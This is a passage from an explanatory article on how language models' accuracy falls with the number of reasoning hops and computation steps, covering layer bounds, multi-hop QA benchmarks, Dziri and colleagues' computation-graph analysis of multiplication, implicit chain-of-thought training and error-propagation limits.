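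L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Four layers are enough for four hops, five for eight and six for sixteen.

The transformer saves layers by working on every position at once. After two layers, it has computed where a single hop leads from each position. In the third layer, it looks up the result at each of those destinations, which gives a two-hop jump from every position. The fourth layer joins two of those into a four-hop jump, and each later layer doubles the length again. Sanford and colleagues also showed that, if a widely accepted conjecture about parallel computing holds, transformers of limited width cannot do the task with substantially fewer layers.

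Trained models matched the formula closely. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. The four-layer model did well on up to four hops, the five-layer model on up to eight, and the six-layer model on up to 16.

This shortcut probably doesn't work for facts held in memory. In a string, every link is in the prompt, so the model can join later links before it has determined which ones it will need. In the question about magnesium, nothing prompts the model to retrieve Hauptmann's birthday until it has identified Hauptmann. The hops then have to happen in sequence, and each needs layers that can retrieve the right fact. This would explain why models did so much better with tables or facts in the prompt, though neither Greenblatt nor Detkov and colleagues tested this directly.

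OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has since exceeded the limit that Greenblatt found. On a lookup task with the links in the prompt, it followed ten hops without errors and without writing out any reasoning. One tester also gave it a question to answer from memory and lengthened the question one hop at a time. The first version asked which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right every time, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30 percent of the time. Each longer version replaced a name with a description. Astra's score fell to 70 percent when Belgrade became the last national capital down the Danube, then to 62 percent when the Danube became the longest river through Ulm, and finally to 20 percent when Ulm became the city of Einstein's birth. Sol never scored above 4 percent on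 these three versions. The results come from 20 to 50 runs of a single question, but the later hops stay the same throughout, so harder facts at the end of the chain cannot explain the fall.

Astra may use its layers more than once, like the looped model of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, and this could explain its lead. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers the reports of such a design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If so, the number of layers alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. Looping gives a model a second chance to look up facts, which may matter more. But the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka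 points out that a larger model would also do more hidden computation before each token, and Astra differs from its predecessors in more than one way.

### Hops with written steps or retrieved documents

Written steps remove the layer limit, and each step can also include latent hops. Allen-Zhu notes that taking two hops per written step instead of one could in principle double the depth of reasoning for the same length of text.

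Models lose very little accuracy between one hop and four when they write out their steps and are given the right passages. In *NovelHopQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) built questions from 83 novels, each requiring information from one to four paragraphs. Seven models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered with a chain of thought. When they received only the relevant paragraphs, their average accuracy fell by one point from one hop to four. The researchers then kept only the questions that every model had answered correctly and asked them again with long excerpts from the novels. This time, accuracy fell by more than 12 points.

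Searching a collection of documents makes the fall steeper still. *MuSiQue*, a widely used set of questions with two to four hops, joins single-hop questions so that each needs the answer to an earlier one. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) gives results by hop count for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, with a system that retrieves documents for it:

| Test | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
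|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, relevant paragraphs only, average of seven models | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Novels, excerpts of 64,000 tokens, average of seven models | 86.4% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| Novels, excerpts of 128,000 tokens, o1 | 88.8% | 84.3% | 81.9% | 78.8% |
| MuSiQue with retrieval, GPT-4o mini | – | 56.8% | 50.6% | 28.9% |

For the 64,000-token excerpts, the independence baseline predicts 56 percent on four hops from the one-hop score of 86.4 percent, well below the measured 73.8 percent. For MuSiQue, it predicts 43 percent on three hops and 32 percent on four from the two-hop score; one measured score is higher than predicted and the other is lower. Neither set of scores collapses at four hops the way latent reasoning does.

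Part of the loss in accuracy on MuSiQue occurs during retrieval, before the model starts to reason. *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) measured the share of necessary passages that appeared among the first five search results. An ordinary search by similarity of meaning found 77.9 percent of them for two-hop questions, 68.9 percent for three hops and 46.2 percent for four. The search found at least one necessary passage for 98.5 percent of questions, but the full set for only 37.6 percent. A four-hop question needs four of the five places, so two irrelevant results are enough to exclude a necessary passage.

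Even when all the necessary passages are in the prompt, accuracy can depend on where they are placed. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested this by moving the necessary documents around in the prompt for three- and four-hop MuSiQue questions. Most models did best when all of these documents were at the beginning. When some were at the beginning and one was in a worse position, accuracy was close to the level for the worse position, not the average of the two. Questions with more hops need more documents, so there are more chances that one badly placed document will lower accuracy.

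Newer models do much better on MuSiQue, but a high score doesn't mean that they took every hop. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions with the supporting passages provided, and their average score was 87.4 percent. The researchers then removed the evidence for one hop at a time from questions that a model had answered correctly, and the model failed only 27.4 percent of the time. In the other cases it could still reach the answer, for instance from memory or from a clue elsewhere in the text. A model can therefore need fewer hops than a question's label indicates, which would make accuracy seem to fall more slowly with hop count than it does.

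Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions with invented names and added complete false trails that led to other answers. Removing the evidence for a hop now caused failure 94.4 percent of the time. With all the evidence present, the three models scored between 68.5 and 83.5 percent, and most of their wrong answers were the endpoints of false trails. Models that wrote out their reasoning could therefore still answer most questions that required every hop.

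A correct answer can also come from poor reasoning. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) graded the written reasoning steps. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 produced fully correct reasoning for 53 percent of two-hop questions, 16 percent of three-hop questions and 9 percent of four-hop questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned well on questions of up to three hops, but in 45 percent of four-hop cases it introduced irrelevant material early in its reasoning. These scores are stricter than root accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the figures in the table.

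On much longer chains, even 2026 models with reasoning lose accuracy when they have to find the route themselves. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked models whether a trail of citations connects two scientific papers, which of several papers a trail reaches, or how many it reaches in total. The prompt contained all the citations, and the paths had 4, 8, 16 or 32 papers (3 to 31 hops). Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 83 and 87 percent on paths of up to 16 papers and 59 percent on paths of 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75 percent at 8 papers to 54 percent at 32.

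Many of these failures came from stopping too early rather than from a wrong step along the path. On yes-or-no questions with 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 models almost always answered that no connection existed. Tran and Saparov added a "none of these" option, which was never correct, to the multiple-choice questions. With this option, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy dropped from 68 to 14 percent and it wrote about half as much, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97 percent.

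## Accuracy and graph size in multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming

Long multiplication is a cleaner test of combining steps than a multi-hop question, because the only facts it requires are how to multiply and add single digits. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and two other exact tasks in early 2023. They described each problem by its computation graph to compare accuracy with the graph's size and shape.

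### The computation graph of 7 × 49

For multiplication, Dziri and colleagues used the long method that children learn at school. They broke it into five operations: multiplying two digits, adding, keeping the last digit of a number, carrying the rest, and joining digits into a number. Their code multiplies the first number by each digit of the second. For 7 × 49, this gives 12 nodes:

- Layer 0 holds the input digits 7, 4 and 9.
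- Layer 1 holds the one-digit products, 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28.
- Layer 2 holds the last digit and the carry of each product: 3 and 6 for 63, and 8 and 2 for 28.
- Layer 3 joins these digits into the partial products 63 and 28.
- Layer 4 moves the 28 one place to the left and adds: 63 + 280 = 343.

Splitting 63 into the digit 3 and the carry 6 matters when the first number has more than one digit, because the carry is then added to the next product.

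The reasoning depth is 4, the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. The average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, 12/4 = 3. A further measure, the reasoning width, depends on each node's shortest distance from an input. In this graph, three nodes are at distance 0, two at distance 1, four at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4. The most crowded distance has four nodes, so the width is 4. (Read literally, the formula in the paper gives the distance itself, which is 2, but the stated aim is to count how many values a solver must keep in parallel.)

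All three measures depend on the algorithm as well as the question. If the same code computes 49 × 7, it has to add 28 and the 6 carried from 63 before it can continue. The answer is still 343, but the graph now has 11 nodes, a depth of 5 and an average parallelism of 2.2.

The graph grows as the numbers get longer. By the same count, multiplying an m-digit number by an n-digit number takes 4mn + 1 computed nodes, plus the m + n input digits, and the graph's depth is 2m + 2.

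| Digits in each number | Nodes | Reasoning depth | Average parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 73 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 111 | 12 | 9.3 |

Longer numbers make the graph both deeper and wider, so a fall in accuracy on longer multiplications can't show whether depth or breadth is responsible.

### Three tasks

In the multiplication task, each number had up to five digits.

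Einstein's puzzle, the second task, is a logic puzzle about a row of houses. In one example, the goal is to work out which of three houses Peter, Eric and Arnold each live in, and each one's favourite sport and car. Arnold lives in the third house. Eric loves basketball and owns the Toyota, which is directly to the left of the Ford. The Ford's owner loves tennis. The tennis and soccer fans are neighbours, so Eric can't live in the middle house. Arnold has the third, so Eric must live in the first. That puts the Toyota in the first house and the Ford in the second, and the rest follows. The inputs of the computation graph are the clues, and every later node is a partly filled table. At each step, the researchers' solver fills whichever cells need the fewest clues.

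The third task comes from dynamic programming, a technique that solves a problem by way of smaller versions of it. The model receives a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5 and must choose the numbers with the highest sum, without choosing two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5, with a sum of 8. The algorithm starts at the right-hand end. If S(i) is the best sum available from position i onwards and a(i) is the number at that position, then

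S(i) = max( S(i+1), a(i) + S(i+2), 0 ).

The three options are to skip the number, to take it and skip its neighbour, or to take nothing. In the example, the best sums from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. A second pass, from the left, finds which numbers add up to 8. Each extra number in the list makes both passes longer.

### The results of 2023

With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to near zero on multiplication of larger numbers, logic puzzles with more houses and attributes, and dynamic programming problems with longer lists. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4's accuracy had already fallen to 4 percent with four-digit numbers.

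This fall is much steeper than the independence baseline predicts. A three-digit product has 37 computed nodes, so a score of 59 percent implies a node accuracy of about 98.6 percent. At that node accuracy, a four-digit product, which has 65 computed nodes, would have a score of 40 percent, ten times the measured score. GPT-4 may not have followed the school method, but any method whose work grows with the number of digit pairs gives a similar prediction. So individual steps probably became less reliable in longer problems, or the model skipped some of them.

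Worked solutions in the prompt helped GPT-4 at most problem sizes, but its accuracy still dropped to zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 to test whether the models had seen too few examples. They used about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly every combination up to three digits by three digits or four digits by two digits, about 142,000 dynamic programming problems on lists of up to five numbers, and 41,000 logic puzzles. GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The researchers also divided the problems by graph depth or width instead of size, and the model again failed on graphs deeper or wider than those it had trained on.

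Training on written steps gave the same pattern. The researchers turned each graph into a worked solution, which the model learned to write before its answer. The model became nearly perfect on the graph sizes it had trained on and failed on anything larger.

Models sometimes begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, an effect called grokking. To look for it, Dziri and colleagues kept training on multiplication long after accuracy had levelled off. They made about 60 passes over the products without written steps, which cost $50,000, and 40 passes over the products with written steps, which cost another $40,000. Accuracy on larger products did not improve. Training on every product up to five digits by five was too expensive to attempt, as they estimated it would cost $12 million without written steps and $700 million with them.

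They also suspected that GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it reads several digits as one token, so they trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch with a separate token for each digit. Its training data contained 90 million multiplication problems using numbers of up to four digits, but it still could not answer test problems with three-digit numbers.

### Graph size as a measure of difficulty

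Across the three tasks, accuracy was lower for graphs with higher average parallelism, but these graphs were mostly deeper too.

Node counts also don't capture some differences between problems of the same size. For example, 400 × 700 and 468 × 735 have graphs of the same shape, but almost every step of the first involves a zero. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures a problem's load as its total number of digits times its number of nonzero digits, which gives 12 for the first product and 36 for the second. Load strongly predicted accuracy, whether the models received the problem as text, an image or speech.

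Accuracy also depends on the number of carries. *Close enough?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on products sorted by how many columns needed a carry. Accuracy fell as carries increased at nearly every problem size. The exception was three digits by four, where products without carries were too rare to be informative. In Dziri and colleagues' graphs, a carry of 0 is a node just like a carry of 8, although the 0 changes nothing in later steps.

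Patil and colleagues tried to separate depth from breadth by giving models two kinds of arithmetic problem. The first was a sum of many one-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4, which makes the graph wide without a long chain of products. In the second, each operation used the result of the one before. The seven models had 8 billion to 235 billion parameters and could write out their steps, but none was built for long reasoning. On the wide sums, all seven got every problem right with up to 12 products, and their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. On the chains, most models had failed by step 7, and none solved any 12-step problems.

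GPT-4o Mini's accuracy fell from 100 percent on chains of four steps to zero on chains of five. Errors that accumulate over more steps lower accuracy gradually, so such an abrupt drop suggests another cause, perhaps something in the test set-up that all the models shared. Patil and colleagues therefore go too far in attributing the collapse on wide sums to a limit of the transformer design.

### Do models match familiar pieces?

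Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match parts of a problem to pieces of computation from their training data and string those pieces together, instead of learning to apply the rules of multiplication. They call this linearized subgraph matching. On their account, it works only when the problem consists of familiar pieces.

To test the idea, the researchers took each node in the fine-tuned model's written solutions, together with everything that led to it, and counted how often that piece of the graph appeared in the training data. In 7 × 49, the piece for the node 63 contains only 7, 9 and 63, while the piece for 343 is the entire graph. For both multiplication and the list task, pieces from correctly answered problems appeared significantly more often than pieces from wrongly answered ones. At large depths, both frequencies went to zero because the researchers had kept the test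 problems out of the training data.

This evidence is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. Easier problems may also have more common pieces, in which case the model could do better on them without matching them to training examples. Part of the difference between right and wrong answers may also come from the definition, which uses the graph the model wrote, including its mistakes. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 61, that piece cannot appear in correct training solutions, so wrong answers would have rarer pieces whatever the model had learned. A stronger test would vary how often certain pieces appear in training and keep everything else the same, as researchers later did with invented facts in two-hop questions.

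Dziri and colleagues also found signs that the models used shortcuts for individual digits. They measured how much an input reveals about an output digit with relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input X is known. The result is 1 if the input settles the digit completely and 0 if it reveals nothing. The last digits of the two numbers settle the last digit of the product, so they score 1: in 7 × 49, the 7 and the 9 are enough to show that the answer ends in 3. The two first digits score about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. But for the second-to-last digit of the product, the best pair of input digits scores only about 0.1.

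As this predicts, the models often got the first and last digits right even when the answer as a whole was wrong. But a model partway to learning the proper method would probably also get these digits right first, since they need the least carrying.

Evidence from later models is mixed. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, compared the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on products up to 99 × 99 with how often those products occur in a large public collection of web text. The rank correlation was 0.27 for the model with half a billion parameters and 0.04 for the one with 72 billion. Sato takes this as a shift from memorising to calculating. However, the largest model got 98.6 percent of the products right, so it made few errors that frequency could explain.

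The mistakes themselves are better support for Sato's view. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 42 for 1 × 21, as if it had mixed up two entries in a table. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 1006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986. The last digit is right but the total is 20 too high, which looks like a carrying error.

Familiarity still mattered for the reasoning models in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models on arithmetic in base 10 and base 7. Base 7 uses the digits 0 to 6, so 3 × 4 (one seven and five units) is written as 15. Long multiplication has a graph of the same shape in either base, but training text contains far less of it in base 7. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of one to ten digits. Within those attempts, the models solved every addition in base 10, but on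 average 40 percent of the multiplications in base 7 remained unsolved, more than for any other combination of base and operation. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, the unsolved share rose from 6 percent with three-digit numbers to 74 percent with four-digit numbers.

This fits the idea that models depend on practice with similar computations, though it doesn't show that they match stored pieces. A model may also convert the numbers to base 10 and back, which adds steps. The limit of 10,240 tokens per attempt may have cut some calculations short.

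### How small models learned long multiplication

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) taught a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. They first trained it to write the partial products before the answer (48 and 360 for 12 × 34). They then removed a few tokens from the start of the written steps, trained the model on what was left, and repeated this until only the question and the answer remained.

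| Model | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, writing out the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, writing out the steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| Independence baseline for GPT-4 with steps | 77% | 67% | 45% | 27% |

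The last row is calculated from GPT-4's score on four-digit numbers and the node counts above. The other rows are measurements by Deng and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 five worked examples in the prompt but did not train it. Even with written steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell much faster than it would have if its errors had been independent and occurred at a constant rate.

The model did worse when the researchers removed 16 tokens of the written steps per pass through the data instead of eight, or removed them from the end instead of the beginning. Even with gradual removal, GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written steps to multiply 11-digit numbers. An earlier method trained a model to reproduce the internal states of another model that wrote out its steps. It raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers from 2 to 96 percent, according to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning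 via Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

These results weaken the claim that models can only match familiar pieces. The model trained on 808,000 examples, but there are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, or roughly one example for every trillion pairs. It had seen the small pieces many times but could not have seen most of the large ones, so it must have learned some procedure that works for nine-digit numbers in general.

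But Deng and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of the same length. They did not test whether a model trained on five-digit numbers could handle nine-digit ones, which is the kind of generalisation GPT-3 failed at. The two papers largely agree on problems of the size seen in training, since GPT-3 was also near-perfect after training on written steps. Deng and colleagues' new finding is that a model can keep that ability after the steps are removed.

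Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside such models to find out why ordinary training fails. A two-layer transformer got every four-digit multiplication problem right when its training examples included intermediate steps that were gradually removed. When trained on answers alone, both it and a 12-layer model got less than 1 percent right.

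Their explanation starts from the columns of a multiplication. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on in one number and b₀, b₁ and so on in the other. Column k of the answer then needs the running sum

ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest carries to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. Column 2 is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, so the answer is 408.

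When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, column 0 of the answer depends on one digit product, column 3 on ten and column 6 on all 16, counting those that affect a column through carries. The model trained on answers alone quickly learned columns 0 and 1 and the leading digit, and later column 2. It never learned columns 3 to 6. Once the easy digits were right, the only errors left to learn from were in the middle, but the model had reached a state where small adjustments no longer improved those digits.

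The successful model had built something like a decomposition tree. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results needed for each column. Long multiplication of four-digit numbers has a reasoning depth of 10 by the count above, but this model has only two layers, which it runs once for each digit it writes. The depth of a textbook algorithm is a poor guide to how many sequential steps a model needs, because the model may learn a shallower way of doing the same calculation.

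Bai and colleagues also got the two-layer model to learn multiplication without written steps by training it to predict the running sum ĉₖ at each digit as a second task. The model reached perfect accuracy. This method requires knowing in advance which intermediate value the model is missing, so it does not apply directly to tasks without a known algorithm.

### Scores since 2023

Models that reason at length before answering can now multiply much longer numbers than GPT-4 could. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early example released in 2024, solved ten five-digit multiplication problems correctly on all three attempts at each. Yuntian Deng told the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* that o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four.

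Reasoning did not help every model. In the same test of five-digit products, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got 4 out of 30 right, while V3 got 28.

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models that wrote little or no reasoning did very poorly on multiplication. The researchers counted how many leading digits were right before the first error, and none of these models averaged more than about nine out of 15. Scores improved only when models could reason at length, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators and saw no sign of calculator use in the models' reasoning, but could not rule it out for commercial models.

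In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 correctly answered all seven products in *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, on each of five attempts. The largest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025. This comparison is weak because the 2025 answer key contained a rounding error for that product, so the test may have rejected correct answers. The product may well also appear in training text, since the two numbers are such an obvious pair, and the test did not rule out calculator use.

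None of these tests shows whether the models can solve problems larger than those they were trained on, because the training data is private. The 2023 experiments could show this for GPT-3 because the researchers chose the training problems.

Progress has been much slower without written reasoning. In 2026, most models working without it answered more than 90 percent of three-digit products correctly, but the leading models still failed on five-digit products, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). GPT-4 had scored 59 percent on three digits and 4 percent on four, so the point at which accuracy collapses has moved by only about one digit.

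High average accuracy can also hide errors on quite small problems. Sato asked GPT-5.2 for every product in order of size and told it to reply with only the number. It made no mistakes when both numbers were 126 or less. Its first error was on 127 × 82, for which it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414.

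## Where errors enter a computation and how they spread

GPT-5.2's answer for 127 × 82 was exactly 100 too low, which looks like a lost carry. But the model replied with only a number, so nobody can tell which step failed. Dziri and colleagues located mistakes in worked solutions from GPT-4 and the fine-tuned GPT-3 by converting each solution into a computation graph and comparing it, node by node, with the graph of the correct algorithm.

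At each node they checked two things. The value is right if it matches the true graph. The step is right if the value follows from the inputs that the model wrote down, even if those inputs are wrong. The two checks give four categories:

- A node is fully correct if its value and its step are right, and the same holds for every node that led to it.
- A local error is a wrong step on right inputs.
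- A propagation error is a right step on inputs of which at least one is wrong.
- A restoration error is a right value reached by a wrong step.

### One planted mistake

Suppose a model working out 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 61 instead of 63, and does everything else properly.

| Layer | Node | True value | Written value | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The three input digits | 7, 4, 9 | 7, 4, 9 | fully correct |
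| 1 | 7 × 9 | 63 | 61 | local error |
| 1 | 7 × 4 | 28 | 28 | fully correct |
| 2 | Last digit of 7 × 9 | 3 | 1 | propagation error |
| 2 | Carry of 7 × 9 | 6 | 6 | propagation error |
| 2 | Last digit and carry of 7 × 4 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | fully correct |
| 3 | First partial product | 63 | 61 | propagation error |
| 3 | Second partial product | 28 | 28 | fully correct |
| 4 | Total | 343 | 341 | propagation error |

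The carry has the right value, because 61 and 63 both start with 6, but it still counts as a propagation error because its input is wrong.

If the model had written 61 + 280 = 343 in the last step, the total would be a restoration error. This could happen if the model had memorized 7 × 49 = 343 and gave that answer regardless of its working. If it had written 61 + 280 = 351, the total would fit none of the four categories, since they don't cover a wrong step that takes wrong inputs and gives a wrong value.

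### Errors by layer

For both GPT-4 and GPT-3, nearly all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but that share fell sharply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models can carry out single steps, perhaps from memory, but fail to combine them correctly.

The results don't require that explanation, because occasional slips at a constant rate would produce the same pattern. In the example above, a single slip caused four propagation errors, and the share of fully correct nodes fell from 100 percent in layer 0 to zero in layer 4, even though the model combined its results properly throughout. If each of the 37 computed nodes in a three-digit product had a node accuracy of 98 percent and errors were independent, 98 percent of the one-digit products would be fully correct, but only 47 percent of the totals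 would be.

DeepSeek's R1 shows a similar pattern when it looks for a path through a large network. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examined R1's reasoning in 20 failed attempts. In 15, R1 overlooked a link it had already listed, and in two it invented one. Its later steps were consistent with the mistake, so it followed the wrong branch and reported that no path existed.

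A step that follows correctly from an earlier error is hard to grade, because it is right given its inputs but wrong as part of the solution. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids this problem by discarding every step after the first wrong one. This works for measuring node accuracy, which covers only steps with correct inputs, but it also removes any evidence of later steps correcting the error.

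### Right answers from wrong working

Restoration errors were common in the logic puzzles and the list task but rare in some multiplication tests. Yet 82.3 percent of the correct final answers on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number had at least one error in the working. These findings are compatible because the model had not trained on products of this size and probably got few of them right, so restored answers could make up most of the correct ones but only a small share of all nodes.

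Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text contained many products with their answers, but rarely the steps in between. This explanation is more plausible for 7 × 49 than for most four-by-two-digit products, of which there are about 810,000. Some of the errors may not have affected the total.

Inferring node accuracy from root accuracy is risky because a right answer can come from flawed working. Suppose a model gets 30 percent of four-by-two-digit products right, each with 33 computed nodes. If the working behind every right answer were flawless, the independence baseline would imply a node accuracy of 96.4 percent. But if 82.3 percent of the right answers had an error in their working, only 5.3 percent of all attempts were flawless, which implies a node accuracy of 91.5 percent. The estimated error rate per node more than doubles, from 3.6 to 8.5 percent. The node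 accuracy of 98.6 percent implied by GPT-4's score on three-digit products may be too high for the same reason.

Later studies have also found many right answers with faulty working. *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether models reason faithfully from a supplied text, found that 49.5 percent of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some, the model used a remembered fact that happened to fit instead of using the text. In others, a later step corrected the mistake. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 82.3 percent, because it is a share of faulty solutions rather than of right answers.

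An error in the working doesn't always mean that the argument for the answer is bad. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 solutions that had a right answer and a reasoning error. Eight of the errors were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists invalid ways of reaching a right answer, including two errors that cancel out and a correct equation that appears after a series of invalid steps. The second closely resembles a restoration error.

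### A limit for width

Dziri and colleagues proved two limits on accuracy, one for independent parts and one for chains. To derive the first, which concerns width, suppose each of n independent parts has probability ε of being wrong. The parts could be the n partial products in a multiplication by an n-digit number. Assume again that the last step combines them without error.

All n parts are right with probability (1 − ε)^n. Otherwise, at least one part is wrong, and the answer can be right only if the wrong parts happen to give the right whole. For example, partial products of 53 and 290 also add up to 343. If c is an upper limit on the chance of such a coincidence, then

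accuracy ≤ (1 − ε)^n + c(1 − (1 − ε)^n) = c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.02, c = 0.001 and n = 50, the limit is 0.36, almost the same as if coincidences were impossible.

For multiplication, the paper gives an upper limit on c of 10^(m − n), where m and n are the numbers of digits in the first and second numbers. The limit becomes tiny as the second number gets longer. But it equals 1 when both numbers have the same length and exceeds 1 when the second is shorter, so in those cases it doesn't restrict c, though coincidences may still be very rare.

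### A limit for depth

The limit for depth applies to chains. Multiplying a long number by a single digit is a chain because each column depends on the carry from the previous one. The list task is also a chain because each best sum depends on the sums to its right.

Let s_n be the chance that the value is right after n steps. There are two ways for this to happen:

- The value was right after n − 1 steps and the model made no fresh error. The probability is (1 − ε)s_(n−1).
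- The value was wrong after n − 1 steps and the next step recovered the right one. If c is now an upper limit on the chance of recovery at each step, the probability is at most c(1 − s_(n−1)).

Adding the two gives

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c)s_(n−1) + c, with s_1 = 1 − ε.

To solve this, look for a level s* that another step would leave unchanged. Setting s* = (1 − ε − c)s* + c gives s* = c/(c + ε). As long as ε + c is below 1, each further step multiplies the distance between the limit and this level by 1 − ε − c. Starting from s_1, the result is

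s_n ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)^(n−1) × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε)).

With ε = 0.02 and c = 0.001, accuracy after 50 steps is at most 0.38, and the limit falls towards a floor of about 0.05. (The informal statement in the paper's main text leaves out the first term, which would wrongly give 0.33, and says that the probability of error "decreases". The appendix has the correct version.)

The floor applies to the limit and doesn't guarantee any accuracy, since c is only the most that recovery could be. If the chance of recovery is exactly c at every step, accuracy equals the limit. The table shows the results for ε = 0.02:

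| Steps | c = 0 | c = 0.001 | c = 0.02 | c = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Floor | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Over ten steps, the chance of recovery makes little difference. Over 100, it decides whether the chain nearly always fails or usually succeeds.

Dziri and colleagues argue that c is tiny because a step has many possible outputs. If a step has K possible outputs and errors are spread evenly over them, a wrong chain returns to the right value with probability about ε/K. The floor is then 1/(K + 1), or about 1 percent for 100 possible outputs. This calculation counts only cases where a second error happens to restore the right value. It leaves out the possibility that the model detects its mistake.

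It also leaves out steps that can give the right result from a wrong input. In the earlier example, the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the first best sum, working from the right, is 2. If a model writes 1 instead, every later sum is still right, because each step takes the largest of several options and the ones affected by the error are never the largest. The model would still choose 3 and 5. Here different inputs give the same output, which Dziri and colleagues treat as rare in all three of their tasks.

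Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, use the same recursion without fixed values for ε and c. They trained a model to estimate, at each step of a written solution, the chance that the step breaks a valid argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. Searches for solutions guided by its scores did 5.6 percent better on average than searches guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established scoring model. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from allowing for repairs.

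### Do the assumptions hold?

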